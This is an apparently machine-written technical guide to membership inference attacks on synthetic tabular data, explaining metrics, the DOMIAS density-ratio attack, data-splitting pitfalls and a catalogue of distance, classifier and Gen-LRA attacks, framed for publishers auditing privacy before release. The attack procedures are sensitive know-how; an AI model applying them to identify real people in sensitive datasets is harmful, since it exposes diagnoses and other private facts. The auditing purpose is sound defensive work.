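# Membership inference scores as a privacy measure for choosing and tuning synthetic data generators

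## What membership inference is and why data publishers measure it

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data used to produce something published, such as a statistical table or a trained model. Synthetic data are artificial records that a hospital, bank or statistics office releases in place of real ones it is not allowed to share. Before release, the publisher can attempt membership inference on its own synthetic data and count how often it succeeds. It can then use that success rate as a measure of privacy to compare synthetic data generators and choose their settings.

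Such a program is called a synthetic data generator. It works in two steps, which Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, call training and sampling. In training, the generator adjusts its parameters until they describe how common each value in the real table is and which values occur together. In sampling, it draws new rows at random from that description. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested five generators. The simplest only counts how often each value occurs in each column and fills every column independently. Others record which columns depend on which, or use a neural network to find patterns. Real records used in training are called members, and other real records are called non-members.

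### How artificial records leak

A synthetic data generator learns its parameters from real people's data, and those parameters may carry more information about those people than about the population at large. This can happen even though no synthetic row belongs to a real person, a point that sellers of synthetic data have emphasized. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) distinguishes two ways this happens.

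Overfitting affects the whole model and typically happens when training runs too long. The generator starts to reproduce chance patterns in its training table along with the real ones. Suppose that blood pressures of 127 and 128 are equally common among a city's cancer patients, but one hospital's table happens to have eleven patients at 127 and two at 128. A well-fitted generator produces the two readings about equally often, while an overfitted one produces far more 127s and repeats hundreds of similar chance imbalances in the other columns. Someone who knows the city's true pattern can then infer that a patient whose values often match the overproduced ones was probably in the table.

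Memorisation is local, and it can occur in a generator that is otherwise sound. Suppose the same table holds one patient of 29 with a tumour that doctors rarely see before 60. No other row lies near hers. Whatever the generator produces in that region rests on her row alone, so an artificial patient who turns up there will have nearly her age, her tumour stage and her blood values. Had she stayed out of the table, the region would be all but empty. Van den Burg and Williams turn this comparison into a score for a record x in a training set D:

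M(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x)

P is the probability that the model gives to x after training. A score of zero means that removing the record from the training data does not change this probability. In the paper's experiments on image models, high scores were not limited to outliers and could appear early in training, so stopping sooner may not prevent them.

Generators of tabular data also memorise training records. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) counted a synthetic row as memorised when its distance to the nearest training row was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By this measure, about 20% of the rows from TabSyn, a leading generator, were memorised on one standard dataset and up to 80% on another. The share generally grew as training went on, and it was higher when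 they cut the training table to a thousandth of its size. Because the measure compares synthetic rows only with training rows, it doesn't show how often a record left out of training would have had an equally close match.

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct demonstration, using generators that write each row as a string of characters, as a language model does. Some of these generators copy runs of digits from their training rows. In one case, the generator had 128 real rows to imitate. Using only the synthetic data, the attack looked for the synthetic string that needed the fewest character changes to match a given record. It separated all 128 rows from the non-members without an error.

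### What the attacker learns

van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, give the case that later authors repeat. A hospital publishes a synthetic cancer dataset. An insurer is considering an applicant and already holds some of the applicant's details, say age, sex, district and test results. It asks whether those details belonged to one of the patients on whose records the hospital trained its generator. Every such patient had cancer, so a confident yes gives the insurer the diagnosis, although the applicant never disclosed it and no published row is the applicant's own.

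*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces membership inference to work by Homer and co-workers, who showed that published summary statistics about a set of genomes could reveal whether a given genome was in the set. The paper also cites a report from NIST, the US standards institute, that classes a successful inference of this kind as a confidentiality violation.

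Not every release is as risky as the one in the insurer example. The insurer must already hold much of the applicant's record, and it learns only what membership implies, which is a great deal for a table of cancer patients but almost nothing for a random sample of the whole population. Even where membership itself is harmless, a test for it should pick up some leaks of other kinds. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved for predictive models that an attacker who can infer a missing attribute better for people in the training data than for other people can use that ability to infer membership. They did not prove the converse, so membership is the easier of the two to infer.

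### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues stated the test as a game that turns on a coin toss. A publisher can play nearly the same game against itself:

1. The publisher sets some real records aside before training. These are the holdout data, and they are certain to be non-members.
2. It trains the generator on the remaining records and samples a synthetic dataset.
3. A coin toss decides whether the next record comes from the training data or the holdout data. The attacker, in practice a program that the publisher runs, receives the record without being told which.
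4. The attacker gives the record a score. A higher score means that it looks more like a member.
5. After many rounds, the publisher compares the scores with the truth.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest in attacking synthetic bank data. The organisers ran the game with exactly half members and half non-members instead of using a coin flip. Contestants gave every record a score between 0 and 1. Ten invented scores like these are enough to define the usual measures of success.

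| Record | Attacker's score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | member |
| B | 0.90 | member |
| C | 0.80 | non-member |
| D | 0.70 | member |
| E | 0.60 | non-member |
| F | 0.55 | member |
| G | 0.40 | non-member |
| H | 0.35 | non-member |
| I | 0.30 | member |
| J | 0.10 | non-member |

The attacker picks a cut-off and labels every record that scores above it a member. With a cut-off of 0.5, the attacker labels six records, A to F, as members. These include four of the five actual members, so the true-positive rate is 80%, and two of the five non-members, C and E, so the false-positive rate is 40%. Accuracy is the share of all records labelled correctly. Here that is four members and three non-members out of ten records, or 70%, while guessing would give 50%. Yeom and colleagues also use the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0.4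 here, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for labelling every record correctly.

If the attacker raises the cut-off to 0.85, it names only A and B and is right both times, so the true-positive rate is 40% and the false-positive rate is zero. Accuracy is still 70%, but an insurer that accuses two people and makes no mistakes is more dangerous to A and B than one that accuses six and is wrong about two. Accuracy at a single cut-off does not show this difference, so many researchers report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. This is the share of members caught when the attacker may wrongly flag only a set share of non-members. If the limit is 20%, or one non-member in five, the cut-off can fall to just above 0.60, and the attacker catches A, B and D, or 60% of members. The MIDST organisers set the limit at 10%, which only makes sense with ten or more non-members.

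AUC does away with the cut-off. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table contains 25 pairs of one member and one non-member. A and B each outscore all five non-members, D outscores four, F three and I one, so the member wins 18 pairs of the 25 and the AUC is 0.72. (The name stands for "area under the curve", the curve being the true-positive rate plotted against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves.)

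This game treats each row as one person, but databases often spread a person's data over several tables. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, built examples in which attacks on single rows did no better than guessing, while an attack that used a customer's whole set of linked transactions was almost perfect. The game also averages over everybody. Stadler and colleagues measure the risk to one chosen person with a different version, in which the attacker first picks a target and the coin decides whether that person's record goes into the training data. This version takes a great deal of computing because the publisher trains the generator afresh in each round.

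### How much the attacker can see

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker has to work with, and three levels of access cover most of the literature.

With no-box access, the attacker sees only the published synthetic data and does not know which generator made them. The attacker may also hold reference data, which are separate real records from the same population. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the cancer case, the insurer's own files could supply these records. With model-known access, the attacker can train the same kind of generator but does not see the trained model. This permits shadow-model attacks, in which the attacker trains many generators, some with the target record and some without, and learns to tell their outputs apart. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the trained generator's internal parameters.

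Authors use these names differently. "Black-box" means no-box access in van Breugel and colleagues and model-known access in Houssiau and colleagues, so a reader comparing two published scores has to check what access each attack had. Access makes a large difference to the score. In the MIDST contest, the best white-box attack on single tables caught 46% of members at a 10% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 10%. The best attack without the trained model caught 25%, although its makers knew the type of generator and had thirty practice models of each type to learn from.

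Researchers disagree about which level of access a publisher should assume an attacker has. Van Breugel and colleagues argue for no-box access with reference data, because a publisher can keep the model private but cannot stop anyone from collecting similar records elsewhere. Ward and colleagues agree in *Synth-MIA*, and add that withholding the model's details defeats model-known attacks. Houssiau and colleagues argue that publishers should assume the attacker knows the generator, since good security practice does not rely on keeping the method secret. The choice depends largely on what the publisher will disclose. For example, a statistics office that documents its methods has already given attackers model-known access.

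### The measures publishers already had

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a procedure puts out. Take any two datasets d and d′ that differ by a single record. A generator M satisfies the limit if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε is stricter. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 1 lets one person's presence make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and an ε of 10 lets it do so by a factor of 22,000. Developers usually meet the limit by adding noise during training, which costs some usefulness. In return it holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the table, and nothing done to the output afterwards can weaken it. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, according to NIST.

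What a given ε means to a data owner is much less clear. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) finds that the values in use vary widely and doubts that any value except 0 has a clear privacy interpretation. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) replies that leakage is hard to estimate by any method and that this is no reason to give up on differential privacy. That is fair, but the paper also credits research on attacks with much of the recent progress in relating ε to actual leakage. In *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Hafner and Sun (2024) note that the standard calculation of ε for neural networks assumes an attacker who sees every step of training. A reader of a synthetic dataset sees only the rows, so the limit may overstate the publisher's actual risk. They argue that statistics offices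 and health-care providers need a demonstration before they will trust such methods, and that a simulated attack can provide one.

Distance to closest record (DCR) is a simpler measure. For each synthetic record, the publisher finds the nearest real one, then reports the median distance or the distance at the 5th percentile. A distance of zero means an exact match. Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, a review from the synthetic data company Gretel, describe a better variant that uses holdout data. If clearly more than half of the synthetic records are nearer to a training record than to a holdout record, the synthetic data reflects something specific to the training data. DCR takes little compute and is widely used, but it is only a proxy for privacy risk. In a table with a few yes-or-no columns, exact matches occur by chance, both for people in the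 training data and for people outside it. As Houssiau and colleagues point out, a match is a problem only if it is more likely when the person was in the training data, and basic DCR doesn't measure that. Ward and colleagues, in *Synth-MIA*, found that similarity measures correlate only weakly with the success of attacks.

### Attack success as the privacy axis

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership inference attack on generative models. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) and *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) followed with attacks based on how close generated samples come to the target record. Several years later, van Breugel and colleagues built a stronger attack, DOMIAS, which divides a record's density in the synthetic data by its density in the population. They proposed that publishers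 run it against several generators, plot each one's AUC against the quality of its data, and choose according to how much vulnerability they will tolerate. They did not offer a low score as proof of privacy, since an attack can show that privacy has failed but not that it has held.

The proposal has since moved towards routine use. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) presents a membership score that data custodians can compute after generating synthetic data and before releasing it. Computing the score is on average 200,000 times faster than running the leading shadow-model attacks.

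## How to run a density-ratio attack on a synthetic dataset

A density-ratio attack compares the density of synthetic rows around a record with the density of the real population there. If the synthetic rows are denser than expected from the population, the record was probably in the training data. DOMIAS, van Breugel and colleagues' version, needs only no-box access (the synthetic dataset but not the generator) and some reference data, so a publisher can run it without training any generator beyond the one under test. The calculation is short, and most wrong answers come from how the publisher splits its real records beforehand.

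### Why density in the synthetic data is not enough

The density at a point is roughly the share of records near it, per unit of space. It is usually higher around a real patient with common values than around one with rare values.

| Record | Density in the synthetic data | Density in the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Rare | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

An attacker who uses only the synthetic density will guess that the common patient was in the training data, since 0.42 is seven times 0.06. This is a poor guess, because many synthetic patients resemble that record simply because many real patients do, and the generator would have produced nearly as many without ever seeing it. The density ratio flags the rare patient instead. The generator puts three times as many synthetic patients around that record as the population warrants, and a likely reason is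 that it trained on somebody with those values.

Several earlier attacks scored a record by the synthetic density or by a stand-in for it, such as the distance to the nearest synthetic row. DOMIAS replaces that score with

A(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

where p_G is the density of the generator's output and p_R the density of the real population. The attacker knows neither exactly and has to estimate p_G from the synthetic data and p_R from the reference data.

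*Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, describes the formula as a likelihood-ratio test, which here compares how probable x is if it came from the generator with how probable it is if it came from the population. Neither possibility is quite the same as x having been in the training data, so *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) objects that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. The objection has merit, because a non-member whose values happen to be close to those of an overfitted member also gets a high score, and better density estimates wouldn't remove that error.

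### Why the ratio does not depend on the units

Recording income as a logarithm instead of in dollars changes the synthetic density but not anyone's privacy. Suppose two records have incomes of 1 and 10, in units of $10,000, and synthetic densities of 0.10 and 0.05. On a natural-log scale, the density at income x is multiplied by x, so the two densities become 0.10 and 0.50. Density alone therefore ranks the first record higher in dollars and the second higher in logarithms. If the population densities are 0.08 and 0.02 in dollars, they become 0.08 and 0.20 in logarithms, so the ratios of synthetic to population density are 1.25 and 2.5 on both scales.

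The general proof takes three lines. Let g be a smooth, invertible map and let y = g(x) be the record in its new form. Near x, the map stretches volume by a factor |J(x)|, where J is the determinant of the map's derivatives. The probability in a small region around x stays the same but now fills |J(x)| times the volume, so both densities shrink by that factor:

p̃_G(y) = p_G(x) / |J(x)| and p̃_R(y) = p_R(x) / |J(x)|

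Dividing the first by the second cancels |J(x)|, which leaves

p̃_G(y) / p̃_R(y) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

The population density must be nonzero wherever the generator produces records, or the ratio is undefined. A purely categorical column is simpler, because renaming its categories doesn't change their probabilities.

The theorem applies to exact densities. An estimate that averages over a fixed distance includes different neighbours on a dollar scale than on a log scale, so the choice of scale and encoding still affects a publisher's scores.

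### The procedure

1. Divide the real records into a training part, a holdout part and a reference part.
2. Train the generator on the training part and sample a synthetic dataset of the size planned for release.
3. Fit one density model to the synthetic data and another to the reference data.
4. Pick equal numbers of training records (the members) and holdout records (the non-members).
5. For each of these records, divide its density under the first model by its density under the second.
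6. Rank the records by this ratio and compute the AUC.

The program subtracts the logarithms of the densities instead of dividing the densities themselves, because a density over many columns can be too small for a computer to store.

### Dividing the real records

The generator cannot learn from records in the holdout or reference part. In van Breugel and colleagues' main experiments, the training part had 500 records, the holdout 500 and the reference part 10,000. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) points out that the test used 22 times as many records as the generator did. A hospital with 20,000 patients that kept to this proportion would train on about 900 of them. The resulting generator would probably overfit more than the one the hospital means to use, so the test would not measure the privacy of the intended generator.

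In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues trained on 80% of the records and split the rest equally between holdout and reference. They argued that practitioners are unlikely to withhold half or two-thirds of their data just to test privacy. With this split, the same hospital would train on 16,000 patients and keep 2,000 each for the holdout and reference sets. This is the better default, although 2,000 records represent the population less accurately than 10,000. If the publisher can get similar records elsewhere, it can use those as the reference data and take only the holdout from its own table.

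The training, holdout and reference sets must not overlap. If a holdout record is also in the reference set, it raises the estimated population density at its own position, which lowers its score. Non-members then become easier to identify for a reason unrelated to the generator, and the AUC comes out too high. If a training record is in the reference set, its score falls in the same way, and the AUC comes out too low.

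If people appear more than once in the data, the publisher should split it by person, not by row. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) uses a public table of 101,766 hospital visits by 71,518 patients, of whom 16,773 had more than one visit. If the split is by row, some patients will have one visit in the training part and another in the holdout. The two visits are likely to be similar, so the attack gives the holdout visit a high score. This counts as a mistake, even though the hospital did train on that patient's data. A split by row can therefore make a leaky generator look safer than it is.

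Family members raise a similar problem, so households or families that entered the real table as units should stay together in the split. In *TAMIS*, Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi (2025) attacked synthetic versions of US survey data in which each person belonged to a household. At the loosest privacy setting of the MST generator, their attack had an AUC of 0.66 on individuals and 0.78 on whole households of five or more. Part of that gap comes from averaging several scores per household, but they also expected households to be easier targets because similar people who enter the training data together add weight to the same region.

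Preparing the columns can also leak information. Numeric columns need a common scale and categories need to be encoded as numbers, but computing the scale from the training records gives the attacker information that no outsider would have. *Synth-MIA* fits these conversions only to the synthetic or reference data. Its benchmark also kept one split fixed and retrained each generator from five random starting points, so differences between runs came from the generator and not from the choice of records.

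### Choosing the density models

DOMIAS works with any density estimator, and van Breugel and colleagues tried two. A kernel density estimator places a small bell curve on every record and adds the curves up:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K_h(x − x_i)

Here n is the number of records x_i, K_h is the bell curve, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. Standard rules set the bandwidth from the number of records and columns. A wide bandwidth smooths over small clumps in the data, while a narrow one makes the estimate follow random variation in the sample.

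The other estimator is a normalising flow, a neural network that learns an invertible map from the data to a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The density is then calculated with the change-of-variables formula used in the proof above. Van Breugel and colleagues used a type of flow called BNAF. Their run on eight columns of housing data took about two hours with the flow and half an hour with kernels.

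The flow improved the attack when data were plentiful, and kernels did better when data were scarce. This was especially true of the population density, because it is the denominator of the ratio, where an error matters more. On synthetic photographs, each first reduced to 128 numbers, DOMIAS with a flow beat attacks based on distances or kernels, most of which scored little better than guessing.

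Ward, Wang and Cheng found the reverse for their own attack, Gen-LRA, which measures how much adding a record to the reference data raises the estimated likelihood of the synthetic rows nearby. Its AUC never rose much above 0.56 with a flow, but passed 0.65 with kernels on the leakiest datasets. They give two reasons. First, a kernel's bandwidth directly sets how local the estimate is, whereas a flow is trained to fit the whole distribution and can smooth away the small clump that reveals a member. Second, Gen-LRA compares two models whose data differ by one record, and random variation in training a flow swamps the difference. Only the first reason applies to DOMIAS, which doesn't make that comparison. For a table with a few dozen columns and a few thousand reference records, it makes sense to start with kernels. A publisher with more data can run both and keep the higher score.

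Kernels work poorly with many columns, because almost every record is then far from every other. They also work poorly with one-hot encoding, which turns a category into a row of zeros with a single 1. Ward, Wang and Cheng number the categories instead, which worked better for their attack than the alternatives they tried. Another option is to model something simpler than the records. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* fits its kernels to the distances between records and their nearest neighbours, and each distance is a single number however many columns the table has.

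It is also possible to estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Train a classifier to tell synthetic rows from reference records, using equal numbers of each. If it outputs the correct probability c(x) that a row at x is synthetic, then c(x) = p_G(x) / (p_G(x) + p_R(x)), and therefore

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

Statisticians have found that estimating a density ratio directly, as the classifier attack does, generally takes less data than estimating the two densities separately, as DOMIAS does. The practical gain looks small so far. Across the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, the classifier attack had an average rank of 4.9 among ten attacks by AUC, and DOMIAS had 5.2.

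For tables of categories, counts can replace both kernels and flows. Andrey and colleagues link the columns in a tree and multiply the shares of records that have each linked pair of values. If stage is linked to age and to district, the density of a patient is

p(age, stage) × p(stage, district) / p(stage)

The attack calculates these shares in both the synthetic data and the reference data, then takes their ratio. MST builds its synthetic data from such a tree, and the attack recovered the correct tree from the synthetic data in every trial. An attack designed for a different generator, PrivBayes, did poorly against MST even though the attack used a more complex density model. So a density model with the same form as the generator can work better than a flexible one, if the attacker knows or can guess which generator the publisher used.

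If densities are estimated by counting records and no reference record has a certain combination of values, the denominator is zero, and the program has to replace it with an arbitrary small number. The ratio can then be enormous for reasons unrelated to membership. Andrey and colleagues suspect that this happened in their attack on PrivBayes at its loosest privacy setting. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.65, while a rival attack that averages many small ratios reached 0.79. Adding a small constant to every count keeps such ratios within bounds.

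### Ranking the records and setting a threshold

A publisher who wants only the AUC can stop at the ranking. Naming members or reporting accuracy also requires a threshold. DOMIAS uses the median ratio of the test records as its threshold and labels every record above it a member. This suits a test set that is half members, because it labels half the records as members, but a real attacker seldom knows the true share.

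That knowledge can matter a great deal. In the household test, where half the targets were members, Andrey and colleagues tried the rival attack on MST with a default threshold and with one set from the known share. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, while its AUC of about 0.75 came from the same scores in both cases. On individuals, of whom only about 5% were members, the same adjustment cut the balanced accuracy of their own attack from 61% to 55%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members labelled correctly.)

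Using equal numbers of members and non-members is mainly a convenience. AUC is computed over pairs of one member and one non-member, so an uneven mix does not change it on average. But equal numbers make 50% the baseline accuracy for guessing, and they mean that a threshold at the median score labels the right number of records as members. *Synth-MIA* uses at most 1,000 of each.

### What the DOMIAS experiments found

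Van Breugel and colleagues ran their main tests on California Housing, a public table of 20,640 records with eight numeric columns. Their generator was TVAE, a neural network that compresses each row to a few numbers and learns to rebuild it. They trained it on 500 records for 2,000 passes, sampled 10,000 synthetic rows and gave the attacker 10,000 reference records. Half the test records were members, and the results are averages over eight runs.

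DOMIAS had a higher AUC than five earlier attacks, and this remained true when van Breugel and colleagues varied the number of training records and the length of training. The results were similar but noisier on a private table of about 40,000 heart-failure patients. Three of the five earlier attacks used no reference data, so DOMIAS was bound to have an advantage over them, as van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge. The other two attacks provide a more informative comparison. One was a classifier in the LOGAN family that separates synthetic records from real ones. The other was a version of GAN-Leaks that corrects the distance to the nearest synthetic row with a second distance based on the reference data. DOMIAS beat both, so an attack's success also depends on how it uses the reference data.

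The conditions suited the attack because a network trained for 2,000 passes over 500 records is very likely to overfit. With many more training records, every attack in the paper fell to nearly 0.5.

An ablation of DOMIAS tested the source of its gain by running the attack with and without division by the population density, each time with kernels and with the flow. Division made by far the larger difference, though the flow helped further once there were enough samples. A publisher with limited time should therefore find good reference data before building a better density model.

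The broader *Synth-MIA* benchmark covers 48 datasets and nine kinds of generator, with a reference split of only 10%. DOMIAS had an average AUC rank of 5.2, against 5.8 for an attack that uses only the synthetic density. Ranks do not show the size of a difference, but the advantage looks much more modest than on California Housing, where DOMIAS had 10,000 reference records and the generator was pushed to overfit.

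A simulation by Ward, Wang and Cheng shows one kind of leak that DOMIAS misses. They drew records with 40 columns from a bell-shaped distribution and made half the synthetic rows noisy copies of training records. When the noise was small, DOMIAS reached an AUC of about 0.69, about the same as the other attacks. At moderate noise its AUC dropped, while Gen-LRA still detected the leak by pooling ten nearby synthetic rows. DOMIAS measures the density at a single point, and moderate noise had spread the copies out around that point. Part of the drop may be due to the set-up, since 500 reference records are very few for a kernel density estimate in 40 columns.

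### How much reference data and from where

The size of the reference set matters because the attacker uses it to estimate the population density, which is the denominator of the ratio. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has values in some small region and that an overfitted generator puts three synthetic rows in 1,000 there. With 10,000 synthetic rows and 10,000 reference records, the attacker can expect 30 synthetic rows and 10 reference records in the region, a ratio of 3. The reference count typically varies by about 3, so the estimate will mostly fall between 2.3 and 4.3. With only 500 reference records, the expected count is 0.5. Three times out of five the region will contain no reference records, and the ratio will be undefined. Kernels reduce this problem by including records further away, but they blur the region's density with that of its surroundings.

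Van Breugel and colleagues varied the number of reference records while keeping the other settings fixed. More records improved the attack, and even a crude density estimate from a few records was better than none. They give no minimum number, and a general one is very unlikely to exist because the number needed grows with the number of columns and the rarity of the records being tested. A publisher can look for the minimum for its own dataset by computing the attack's AUC with a quarter, half and all of the reference data. If the AUC is still rising when all the data is used, an attacker with more reference records would achieve a higher AUC than the one measured.

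An attacker may have no individual records. In a test of this case, DOMIAS received only the mean and standard deviation of one column, median income. The attack modelled income as a bell curve with those two values and treated all values in every other column as equally likely. Its score for a record was the synthetic density divided by the height of the bell curve at that income. This still beat the versions with no population information. Statistics offices publish figures like these for whole countries, so a publisher cannot assume that attackers will lack them.

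Reference data can also come from the wrong population. Van Breugel and colleagues imagined a health-care provider that publishes synthetic data about diabetics, and an attacker whose reference data include other patients as well. If a share s of the reference records comes from non-diabetics, the attacker's estimate of the population density is

(1 − s) × p(x | diabetic) + s × p(x | not diabetic)

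In an invented example, two patients each have a density of 0.02 among diabetics and 0.03 in the synthetic data, so both should score 1.5. The first patient's values hardly occur among non-diabetics, while the second's have a density of 0.06 in that group.

| Share of non-diabetics in the reference data | Score of first patient | Score of second patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
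| 80% | 7.5 | 0.6 |

The experiment used the heart-failure table and raised the share of non-diabetics in the reference data from zero to 80%. The attack weakened as the share grew, but for small shifts it lost little and still outperformed the version without reference data. At 80%, the attacker is mostly measuring how typical of diabetes each patient is. The test records also followed the shifted population, and non-diabetics are easy to rule out as members of a diabetic table, so the true loss from poor reference data may be larger than the measured loss.

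A publisher should test with reference data that match the training population as closely as possible, ideally a random part of the same table. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend this because it measures the worst case. A poorly matched reference set usually weakens the attack, so the test may understate the risk from a real attacker with better reference data, such as an insurer with its own files.

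### False alarms from a mismatched holdout

If the members and the holdout records differ in anything besides membership, the attack can separate them by that difference and falsely indicate a leak.

Tapre found this in a table from a bank's marketing campaign. He had reduced customers with a positive outcome to 3% of the training part, while they still made up about 11.7% of the holdout. He then tested 50 "clean" releases, made of real records with no link to the training part, so any alarm had to be false. An attack based on distance to the nearest released record raised an alarm for 32% of them. Positive customers lay further from the mostly negative releases, and the holdout had a larger share of them, so holdout records looked like non-members because of their class mix. When he ran the same attack within each class, the false alarm rate fell to about 5%.

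Tapre's result is for a distance attack, but a density ratio can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a generator leaks nothing and reproduces the 3% exactly, and the reference data have the holdout's 11.7%. Every positive record then scores 0.03 / 0.117, or 0.26, and every negative record scores 0.97 / 0.883, or 1.10. Members are more often negative, so they more often have the higher score, and the AUC is 0.54. This error is large enough to matter, because the best attack on each dataset in the *Synth-MIA* benchmark also averaged an AUC of 0.54 against CTGAN, a widely used neural generator. If the reference data had the training part's 3% instead, all the ratios would be 1 and the false alarm would disappear.

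*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) found the same effect in predictive models. It compared 2,000 members with 2,000 non-members from the same distribution, and then with 2,000 non-members whose average values had been shifted. The attack looked stronger in the second comparison, purely because of the shift.

Before running any attack, a publisher can check whether members and non-members differ systematically. *FiMMIA* (2025) does this by training a simple classifier to tell them apart from the records alone, without the generator or its output. If the classifier does better than guessing, the two groups differ, and an attack's score counts as evidence of a leak only if it exceeds the classifier's. Most of the text and image benchmarks that *FiMMIA* examined failed this check badly. One common cause is collecting the two groups at different times, so a hospital that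 trains on last year's admissions and holds out this year's is likely to fail too. A random split by person usually avoids the problem. If the publisher has deliberately rebalanced the training part, it should subsample the holdout and reference parts to match, or compute the AUC separately within each class.

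## How to choose which attacks to run

No single attack is best for every table and generator. Most attacks that need only the synthetic data and some reference data finish in seconds, so a publisher should run all of them rather than pick one in advance. Deciding whether to add shadow-model attacks is harder, because they can find leaks that the quick attacks miss but may require training the generator more than a thousand times for each record tested.

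### Distance, counting and classifier attacks

The quick attacks all compare a record with the synthetic rows around it. The times in this table are averages that Ward and colleagues measured for *Synth-MIA*, a free software library of attacks.

| Attack | Score for a record | Reference data? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Minus the distance to the nearest synthetic row | No | 0.14 |
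| Corrected nearest neighbour | Distance to the nearest reference record, minus distance to the nearest synthetic row | Yes | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo | Share of synthetic rows within a set distance | No | 1.2 |
| Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) | Synthetic rows divided by reference records among the nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.12 |
| Classifier | Estimated probability that the record is synthetic | Yes | 2.8 |
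| DOMIAS | Synthetic density divided by population density | Yes | 0.5 |
| Gen-LRA | Rise in the likelihood of nearby synthetic rows when the record joins the reference data | Yes | 27 |

The nearest-neighbour attack detects near-copies of training rows. Without reference data, it also gives high scores to common records. Suppose two records each lie 0.2 from the nearest synthetic row, but the nearest reference record is 0.2 from the first and 1.5 from the second. The corrected scores are 0 and 1.3, so the second record looks far more like a member. (*Synth-MIA* prints this formula with both distances subtracted, which would rank the two records the other way round. It is probably a misprint, but users should check the sign in the code.)

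Monte Carlo attacks count the synthetic rows within a chosen radius of a record instead of measuring one distance, so they can detect a cluster of loose copies even when none is a close match. If the radius is too small, nearly every count is zero, and if it is too large, the count mostly reflects how common the record is.

DPI pools the synthetic rows with the reference records and takes the nearest few to the target, so it needs no fixed radius. The score is the number of synthetic rows among those neighbours divided by the number of reference records. If 15 of the 20 nearest are synthetic and 5 are reference records, the score is 3. A neighbourhood with the same mix as the whole pool scores 1 if the two sets are the same size, but 8 if there are 16,000 synthetic rows and 2,000 reference records. This doesn't affect the ranking of records or the AUC. In *Synth-MIA*, DPI had the best average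 rank of ten attacks by AUC but the worst for catching members without any false alarms. A likely reason for the poor result is that 20 neighbours allow only 21 different scores, so members and non-members tie at the top.

Among the classifier attacks, LOGAN uses a neural network, and a later version in TAPAS, Houssiau and colleagues' attack library, uses an ordinary classifier such as a random forest. These attacks can detect overfitting that involves many columns at once, but they can also learn differences between synthetic and real data that are unrelated to membership. For example, if the generator produces incomes with decimals and the real table has whole dollars, a classifier can separate synthetic from real rows perfectly by the decimals alone. This doesn't help it identify members, because every record it scores in the test is real.

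*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* turns the distance d from a record to its nearest synthetic row into a probability:

P(member | d) = f₁(d) / (f₁(d) + f₀(d))

Here f₁ is the density of such distances among members and f₀ the density among non-members. A publisher can estimate both because it knows who the members are. An outsider doesn't know this, so the paper's "realistic" version labels records whose distance is below some threshold as supposed members and the rest as non-members. The resulting probability always falls as distance grows, so it ranks records in the same order as the plain distance and has the same AUC. The paper's gains for this version are in the F1 score, which depends on a cut-off.

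A publisher whose generator is a language model should also run the string attack described earlier, and one whose generator produces linked tables should also run the linked-table attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) presents both attacks, which find leaks that attacks on the columns of a single row miss.

### Gen-LRA

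With kernel density estimates, the rise in likelihood that Gen-LRA measures has a simple form. Let p(s) be the density at a synthetic row s, estimated from m reference records. Adding the target x changes it to

p′(s) = (m · p(s) + K(s − x)) / (m + 1)

where K is the bell curve that the estimator places on each record. Dividing by p(s) gives

p′(s) / p(s) = 1 + (K(s − x) / p(s) − 1) / (m + 1)

When m is large, the logarithm of this ratio is close to its last term. Gen-LRA adds up the logarithms over the k synthetic rows nearest to x:

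score(x) ≈ 1/(m + 1) · Σ [K(s − x) / p(s) − 1]

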